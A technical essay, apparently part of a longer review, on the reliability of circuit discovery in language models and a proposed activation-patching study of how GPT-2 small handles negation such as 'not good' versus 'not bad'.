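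Their test for circuits was also weaker than Wang and colleagues' three criteria, because it required only that the circuit give the right answers with everything else deleted. In the invented example with heads A and B, the circuits {A, D} and {B, D} would both count as perfect, but neither is complete. A completeness test would exclude some of the 85 circuits, but it might not settle which logic gates the rest implement.

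### Circuits that change with the data

A discovery method may also return a different circuit each time, even for the same model and task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and used each to search for a circuit. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases.

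| Data used for the new circuits | Mean overlap between circuits | Prompts where the circuit and model disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random resamples of the same prompts | 0.561 | 44 |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.790 | 30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15 |

The overlap here is between connections, not components. If two circuits have 20 connections each, an overlap of 0.56 means they share about 14. The rows aren't fully comparable because the researchers didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, a task on which the circuits' answers often differed from the model's.

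Some of the instability exists even without approximation. When the researchers patched each connection exactly in GPT-2 small, the effects typically varied between prompts by about half their average size. Gradient estimates often varied by more than their average. Averaging over 100 independent prompts should reduce a variation of 50 per cent to an uncertainty of about 5 per cent in the mean. Choosing which connections to keep probably adds much of the instability, since a tiny change can move a borderline connection across the cut-off.

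Method choices had an even larger effect in the instruction-tuned Llama model. When the task was to continue a date range with a later year, two EAP-IG settings produced very different circuits that performed similarly. The circuits had 10 and 28 connections, with only three in common, and each disagreed with the model on about 20 per cent of prompts. The "Mary" and "John" results are less informative. Those circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on 69 to 82 per cent of prompts, and searches that fail to find a working circuit could easily produce different circuits.

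Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from the ambiguity in the XOR network. More data or better estimates might reduce instability, but when several circuits fit all possible data equally well, more data can't rule any of them out. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 across 100 resamples before calling a circuit stable.

Their results don't necessarily contradict the high consistency that Li and Subramani found, because the two studies counted different things. A search can select the same MLP blocks each time but different connections between them. The overlap measure also weights all connections equally, so a circuit can score as unstable even if its most important connections stay the same. For negation, reporting how often each head and connection appears across resamples would be more useful than publishing a single diagram.

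### Circuits with guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (2026) turns this idea into a formal guarantee. It uses randomised smoothing, which repeats the search on many versions of the dataset, each with random examples deleted. The method keeps or rejects a component if enough of the searches give the same result, and otherwise leaves it undecided. The resulting circuit provably stays the same under a limited number of changes to the data. According to the paper, certified circuits are also smaller and work better on data unlike the original examples.

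Most tests use a sample of prompts, so a circuit could fail on inputs that nobody tried. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software for verifying neural networks to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full model's over a continuous range of inputs, or over a range of values patched into the components outside the circuit. It also proves that circuits are minimal in several senses.

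Neither guarantee means that the circuit is the right explanation, since a search that always returned the same general-purpose MLP blocks would be very stable. Continuous ranges suit images better than words, because no smooth change turns "good" into "bad". A narrow range around the embedding of "good" may contain no other word, and a wide one includes many vectors that the model never receives as input.

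### The case for circuit claims

Claims about a circuit look strongest when they predict something new, as Wang and colleagues' circuit did for prompts that repeat both names. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit, but a circuit chosen by chance wouldn't have led to them.

Agreement between independent methods is also hard to explain as noise. Yamagiwa and colleagues' weight analysis recovered some of the links in the same circuit, and the sentiment studies by Tigges and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues found three of the same heads in GPT-2 small using different prompts. Claims about individual heads with large effects may therefore be more reliable than claims about a circuit's exact boundary.

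Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic defence of explanations that aren't unique, which is that an explanation only has to let us predict and control the model's behaviour. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This is a good answer for someone who wants to change how a model handles "not", but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know *where* the model combines "not" and "good", because two circuits that place this step in different components can't both be right about the intact model.

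Overlap between tasks may also be a genuine finding instead of a failure. Li and Subramani suggest that models could learn general operations, such as retrieving a relevant word, and reuse them. They cite earlier work in which a task about coloured objects used 78 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for "Mary" and "John". Similar tasks could well share an algorithm, but that explanation is less convincing for addition and science questions, whose circuits also overlapped.

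### Models with a known circuit

The most direct way to test a discovery method is to use a model whose circuit is already known. Tracr can build such a model by compiling a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Miller and colleagues studied a compiled model that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For "x a x a", the output at the last position is 0.5.

The model has two layers with one head each, but the program uses only the first MLP block and the second layer's head.

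1. At each position, the MLP block marks whether the character is "x".
2. The head averages these marks over the positions up to the current one.
3. The output is that average.

In this model, an MLP block detects a symbol and a head combines it with its context, a simple version of the division of work that researchers hope to find in GPT-2. The correct circuit seems obvious except for one connection, which is open to dispute. The head also reads each character's position directly from the input, and it needs these positions to compute where to attend. Positions are the same in every text of the same length, so replacing their values with those from another text of that length changes nothing, but setting them to zero breaks the model.

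Conmy and colleagues included this connection in the correct circuit when they tested three discovery methods in 2023. The methods replaced activations with those from other texts, so they couldn't detect the connection and seemed to fail. Miller and colleagues removed it from the correct circuit and adapted two of the methods to score connections instead of whole components. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly. But a program compiled into a few components has none of the redundancy or superposition of a trained language model, so recovering its circuit is only a minimum requirement for a discovery method.

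### Models trained to have simpler circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained language models with most weights forced to zero, so each component had only a few connections. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of several simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted text about equally well. Deleting a circuit while keeping the rest of the network severely damaged performance, so the circuits passed a test of necessity as well as sufficiency.

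Results from these models may not apply to GPT-2, because training under such a severe constraint could lead a model to solve the same task differently. A sparse model might handle "not" with one head and a few neurons, while GPT-2 uses many heads that back each other up. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a large share of the sparse models' remaining weights could be interpreted individually, but that this was not true of the dense models, which included Pythia-70M.

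The OpenAI study partly links sparse and dense models by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, together with "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's at a series of layers. The training requires text prediction to remain good when some layers come from the sparse model and others from the dense one. A researcher could then find a negation component in the sparse model, change its output, and convert the change into the dense model's activations to see whether the dense model's answer also changes. If it does, the two models use the converted information similarly at that layer. They may still have computed it differently, since good predictions across the bridges don't require the steps between bridges to match.

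## A study that would separate word detection from context integration

A researcher could draw the component-level map of GPT-2 small that Hatua calls for by varying the word and its context independently and measuring how every component responds to each. The design proposed below combines the methods already described. Its scores, thresholds and example components are invented.

### Crossing the word with the context

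Each test item is a set of four sentences that differ only in the adjective and the word before it: "The film was indeed good. I", "The film was indeed bad. I", "The film was not good. I" and "The film was not bad. I". "Indeed" keeps the sentences the same length, as it does in the prompts of Zhou and colleagues. "Very" would be worse because it strengthens both adjectives, which would mix the effect of intensifying a word with that of negating it.

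The score is the average logit of positive continuations, such as "loved" and "enjoyed", minus the average logit of negative ones, such as "hated" and "regretted". Unlike Hatua's probe, this score depends on what GPT-2 would write next.

| | good | bad | good − bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| indeed | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| not | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| not − indeed | −3 | +3 | −6 |

"Not" lowers the score of "good" by 3 and raises the score of "bad" by 3, so its average effect is 0. A study that averaged over the two words would conclude that "not" does nothing. The difference between the two effects is the interaction:

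interaction = (−3) − (+3) = −6

An interaction of 0 would mean that "not" shifts both words equally, as it would if it only added a negative tone. The interaction can be nonzero without a full reversal. If "not good" scored +1 and "not bad" scored −1, GPT-2 would still get both signs wrong, but the interaction would be (−1) − (+1) = −2. The measure can therefore detect the kind of model that Zhou and colleagues found, which responds to "not" but often gives the wrong answer.

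### The same contrast for each component

For each component, the researcher runs one of the four sentences and replaces the component's output at one token position with its output from another. The effect is the original score minus the patched score. Four swaps give the same contrasts as the table above:

- word swap after "indeed": run "indeed good" with the output from "indeed bad"
- word swap after "not": run "not good" with the output from "not bad"
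- context swap on "good": run "not good" with the output from "indeed good"
- context swap on "bad": run "not bad" with the output from "indeed bad"

Replacing everything in the model would give effects of +4, −2, −3 and +3. The context contrast is the third effect minus the fourth, which is −6 for the whole model. Individual components might look like this:

| Component | Word swap, "indeed" | Word swap, "not" | Context swap, "good" | Context swap, "bad" | Context contrast | Label |
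|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | lexical |
| B | 0 | 0 | −2 | +2 | −4 | contextual |
| C | +1 | −1 | −2 | +1 | −3 | both |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | neither |

Component A is a pure word detector whose output is the same in both contexts, so the context swaps have no effect. Its word-swap effect changes sign after "not" only because later components reverse the signal.

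Component D responds to "not" and affects the answer, but it lowers the score by the same amount for both adjectives. It doesn't change what either adjective contributes, so it fails the test for integration.

Each component gets one of four labels, depending on whether it has a word effect, a context effect, both or neither. It has a word effect if the effect of either word swap is statistically reliable and at least 0.2 in size, which is 5 per cent of the model's own effect after "indeed". It has a context effect if its context contrast is reliable and at least 0.3, which is 5 per cent of the model's own contrast of 6. A component with only a word effect is lexical, and one with only a context effect is contextual.

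The researcher should conclude that an effect is absent only if its whole 95 per cent confidence interval lies within the threshold on either side of zero. Without this requirement, a noisy measurement would count as evidence that a component does not use context. Components that meet neither standard remain unclassified.

Each label applies to one component at one position. The rule applies only from the adjective onwards, because at the position of "not", swapping the context replaces the current word. Even at those positions, a "lexical" head near the end of the sentence may only be copying the adjective's polarity from an earlier position. Swapping words of the same polarity as well, such as "good" and "great", helps to separate polarity from word identity.

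### Combining signals or passing them on

The label "both" leaves open whether a component combines the word with "not" or receives a finished result. It could also carry the two signals side by side without combining them. A calculation on the component's outputs can test for this last possibility. If the signals simply add, then

output("not good") = output("indeed good") + output("not bad") − output("indeed bad")

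Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 for "not good" and 0 for the other three phrases. The formula predicts 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 for "not good", so adding the words' separate effects can't explain the neuron's response. Patching the predicted output into the "not good" run removes only the part due to the combination of words, and the change in score measures how much the answer depends on that part.

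To find where the combination arises, the researcher can apply the formula to the component's input instead, so that the component receives the word and the context as separate signals that are only added together. If the output still contains a combined part, the component created it. Otherwise, an earlier component probably did.

These constructed vectors don't come from any real sentence, and the rescaling before each component can itself create small combinations. Repeating the calculation with "indeed" and "also", where there is almost nothing to combine, would show how large the resulting errors are.

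### Behaviour and alignment

The patching is pointless unless GPT-2 shows the interaction. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* reports that the model failed on 25 per cent of pairs about driving vehicles, 51 per cent of pairs about having an object, and every pair about what someone likes. The doubts about the paper's scoring apply to these figures too, but a result from one template clearly can't be assumed to hold for the others. Before looking at any component, the researcher should measure the interaction separately for each template and drop any template where it is near zero.

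Dropping individual sentences is riskier because it keeps only the cases where the mechanism works. The main results should include every sentence in the chosen templates, with the successful ones reported separately.

A suitable set would have 500 items, made from 20 pairs of adjectives and 25 subjects. Every adjective and continuation should be a single token, and a program should check that all four sentences in an item have the same length and the same token positions. Wessel (2026) checked prompts this way in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, a study of how models continue patterns such as A B A. Items with the same adjectives aren't independent, so confidence intervals should come from resampling the 20 adjective pairs rather than the 500 items.

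### Single components, then groups

The next step is to patch all 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, one position at a time. The sentences are identical before "not" or "indeed", so only four positions matter: that word, the adjective, the full stop and "I". For the word swaps, only the last three matter.

Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. With 144 heads, six or seven would pass by chance if the effects followed a normal distribution. Wessel's stricter test randomly flips the sign of each pair's score and records the largest average effect among all heads. It repeats this 5,000 times and counts a head as significant only if its effect exceeds the 95th percentile of those maxima. The negation study should use absolute values, since relevant heads can have positive or negative effects, and should flip the signs of all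 items with the same adjective pair together.

The study should also patch in both directions. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of putting a component's corrupted output into a clean run equals the effect of putting its clean output into a corrupted run, plus a term for the component's interaction with the rest of the model. In the "Mary" and "John" task, restoring head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small raised the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.29. A study that patched in only one direction would rank this head either first or twelfth, depending on the direction.

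The two directions agree best when the prompts are very similar. Their rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, and 0.51 for the "Mary" and "John" task with three unrelated names. This result favours one-word swaps such as "good" to "bad". But a search with similar prompts can also miss heads. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names, all four induction heads fell out of the top 26. A second search should therefore use a more distant donor sentence with neither a negation nor a sentiment word, such as "The film was shown twice. I".

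Single effects don't predict what happens when several components change together. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads helped the right answer when the circuit was intact and hurt it when the circuit was gone. For any two heads, the extra effect is

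joint effect − effect of head 1 − effect of head 2

If both heads help and the extra effect is negative, one probably depends on the other, as when the first supplies "not" and the second uses it. A positive value suggests that they back each other up. Head 2 in layer 10, a backup head, had an effect of only 0.05 on its own but 0.31 once the name movers were replaced. The signs are harder to interpret when one head works against the answer, so the study should report the single effects beside the joint one.

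With 20 candidate components, there are 190 pairs to test. Larger groups should be chosen by layer, because the three word-assembly heads in Llama-2 mattered most together. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first, and windows of several layers only if the single-layer effects are small. In their tests, patching a window typically gave a peak at least 20 per cent higher than the sum of the single-layer effects, so a window's effect should be attributed to the window as a whole.

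### Edges, neurons and features

Path patching can then test the connections between the candidates, with the MLP blocks held fixed so they can appear as separate steps. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, this can also show whether a component passes on another's signal or only strengthens or weakens it. For negation, the important paths run from "not" through a head to the adjective, and from there through an MLP block to the last token.

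The study should then split the leading MLP blocks into neurons, and into transcoder features if the neurons are hard to interpret. The four swaps and the labelling rule also work for these smaller units, but the thresholds would have to be lower. A block labelled "both" might contain separate lexical and contextual neurons, with none that respond to the combination.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that when the unit is a direction in activation space, the size of the change in logit difference is a better measure than the share of answers that flip. It also warns that patching a direction can create an illusion by changing the output through a route the model doesn't normally use. The researcher should therefore check that the neuron or feature varies along that direction in the unpatched sentences.

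### The number of runs

| Step | Calculation | Patched runs |
|---|---|---|
| All heads, one swap at one position | 144 × 500 | 72,000 |
| All heads and MLP blocks, one swap at one position | 156 × 500 | 78,000 |
| All four swaps at every relevant position | 78,000 × 14 | 1,092,000 |
| The same in both directions | 1,092,000 × 2 | 2,184,000 |
| Pairs among 20 candidates, one swap at one position | 190 × 500 | 95,000 |
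| All edges, one swap at one position | 32,491 × 500 | 16,245,500 |
| All MLP neurons, one swap at one position | 36,864 × 500 | 18,432,000 |

The 14 comes from two context swaps at four positions and two word swaps at three. About two million runs is feasible because the sentences have only seven tokens and the model can process hundreds of them at once. With a model this small, there is little reason to estimate the effects of heads and blocks instead of measuring them with exact patching.

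Gradients save much more computation on edges and neurons. Edge attribution patching would score every edge for 500 pairs with 1,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes. Relevance patching is better for the MLP blocks, where ordinary gradients can fail badly. The researcher should then patch the 500 highest-ranked neurons exactly, along with 500 chosen at random from the rest. If several of the random neurons have large effects, the gradient search has missed important ones.

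### Controls

A null patch, which replaces an output with itself, should change nothing. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* used one to check that the patching code worked. The other controls test whether an effect is specific to negation.

Wessel compared the circuit's heads with an equal number of random heads from outside it. In one test on Gemma 2-2B, patching the circuit raised accuracy from 17 to 88 per cent, while patching random heads lowered it to 9 per cent. In a similar test on Llama 3.1-8B, patching random heads raised accuracy from 60 to 67 per cent, so zero change isn't always the right baseline. Wessel matched the number of heads but not their layers. A negation study should match both, because a head's effect can depend on its distance from the output, and should repeat the random draw at least 100 times.

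**Unrelated words.** Wessel also took activations from prompts that followed the same rule with entirely different tokens. For one group of heads in Llama, accuracy was 83 per cent with both these activations and those from matching prompts. In Gemma, it was 54 per cent with different tokens and 71 per cent with matching prompts. The equivalent test here is to insert a head's output from "The soup was not warm. I" into "The film was indeed good. I". If the score falls as much as it does with a matching donor, the head carries a general negation signal. If the score doesn't change, the head may carry something specific to "not good". A donor such as "The soup was indeed warm. I" should have little effect in either case.

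**Neutral insertions.** Replacing "indeed" with "also" should give a context contrast near zero. Replacing "indeed" with "very" tests whether a head responds specifically to "not". A head that responds equally strongly to "very" and "not" probably attaches modifiers in general, as some heads did in Rivière and Trott's tests with ambiguous nouns.

**General damage.** Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can change a logit difference just by damaging the model, which moves the scores towards zero. The two-by-two design can reveal this. If damage halves all four scores, the interaction shrinks from −6 to −3, but the difference between "indeed good" and "indeed bad" also halves, from 4 to 2. Removing a component that only carries "not" should shrink the interaction but leave that difference at 4.

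Researchers should rerun the whole search on at least 100 resampled datasets, then report how often each component and edge reappears and how often its label changes.

### Tests on new material

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow prompts for exploring a model and a wide range for confirming a circuit. The researcher should fix the list of components and their labels before the confirmation tests. The circuit then has to reproduce the interaction when all activations outside it come from other sentences. It should also pass the completeness test, since backup heads could hide half of the mechanism.

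The study would first test new adjectives, because a circuit that works only for "good" and "bad" may be a set of memorised phrases. It would then test other negators, such as "never" and "hardly". Zhou and colleagues name three forms of negation that their study left out: negation inside a word ("unhappy"), adverbs such as "seldom", and pronouns such as "nobody". Each needs a neutral counterpart with the same number of tokens.

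The researcher should also try sentences where "not" applies to something else. In "The film was not long but good. I", replacing "not" with "indeed" should affect "good" and "bad" about equally. A component that still shows a large context contrast here is responding to "not" regardless of what it negates.

The same two-by-two design works for ambiguous words. "Terrifying" is praise for a horror film but usually not for a family film, while "boring" is bad in both. When the two adjectives are crossed with the two genres, the interaction is the effect of genre on "terrifying" minus its effect on "boring". If the components that handle "not" also produce this interaction, GPT-2 may have a general mechanism for adjusting words to their context. If they don't, "contextual integration" covers at least two separate mechanisms.

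Natural text has no matched sentences, so the researcher could instead collect reviews with negated and non-negated adjectives, disable the proposed route from "not" to the adjective, and measure how well GPT-2 predicts the words that follow. Predictions should get worse after negated adjectives and stay about the same after the others.

### Results that would count against two stages

A fair test of Hatua's two-stage account, with detection in layers 0 to 3 and integration mainly in layers 8 to 11, requires the researcher to write down beforehand which results would contradict it. Any of these would:

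- Disabling the contextual components in layers 0 to 3 removes a quarter or more of the interaction. The layer 1 head that Tigges and colleagues found attending from "hesitate" to "not" makes this a real possibility.
- The first component to create a combined signal, rather than receive one, lies well before layer 8. Late layers would then be using the result of integration.
- Most of the important components carry the label "both" at every depth, so the two functions have no separate locations.
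- The combining components read the adjective's embedding directly, and disabling the early lexical components barely changes their output. Detection would then need no stage of its own, at least for single-token words.
- Different adjectives or negators depend on different components at different depths.

The fourth result would not apply to words split into several tokens, which GPT-2 has to assemble first. A second version of the study could use pairs of such words that share a token, as in Busigin and Pinter's experiments.

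If no single component has a strong effect, the result will be harder to interpret, because integration could be spread across many heads or backup heads could be masking the effect of the important ones. The group patches should distinguish these cases before anyone treats the result as evidence against two stages. If the lexical and contextual components do separate by depth, and the separation also holds for new adjectives and negators, the result would support the two-stage account, which the experiment could easily have contradicted.

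### Changes for a larger model

Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so patching every head on 500 pairs takes 512,000 runs per position. That is seven times as many runs as for GPT-2 small, on a model with nearly 70 times as many parameters, so the search needs almost 500 times as much compute. It makes sense to use gradients to estimate the effects of heads too, then run exact patching on the top candidates and a random sample from every layer. The sample should include extra heads from early layers, because gradients tend to underestimate their effects.

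The heads in Llama 3.1-8B are also less separate than those in GPT-2. Each set of keys and values serves four heads, so patching a key or value changes all four. Wessel avoided this by patching each head's output before the model mixed it with the others. This identifies which head matters, but not whether its attention or the content it copies matters. Testing that requires patching the shared keys and values, which gives a less precise answer.

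Interactions between components may also be a bigger problem in larger models. On the "Mary" and "John" task, the correlation between the two directions of patching fell from 0.51 in GPT-2 small to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A larger share of the budget should therefore go to groups of components. The researcher also has to find the heads again in each model, because similar heads can appear in different layers even across two training runs of the same small model. The researcher can reuse the set of sentences, the labelling rule and the list of results that would count against the account.
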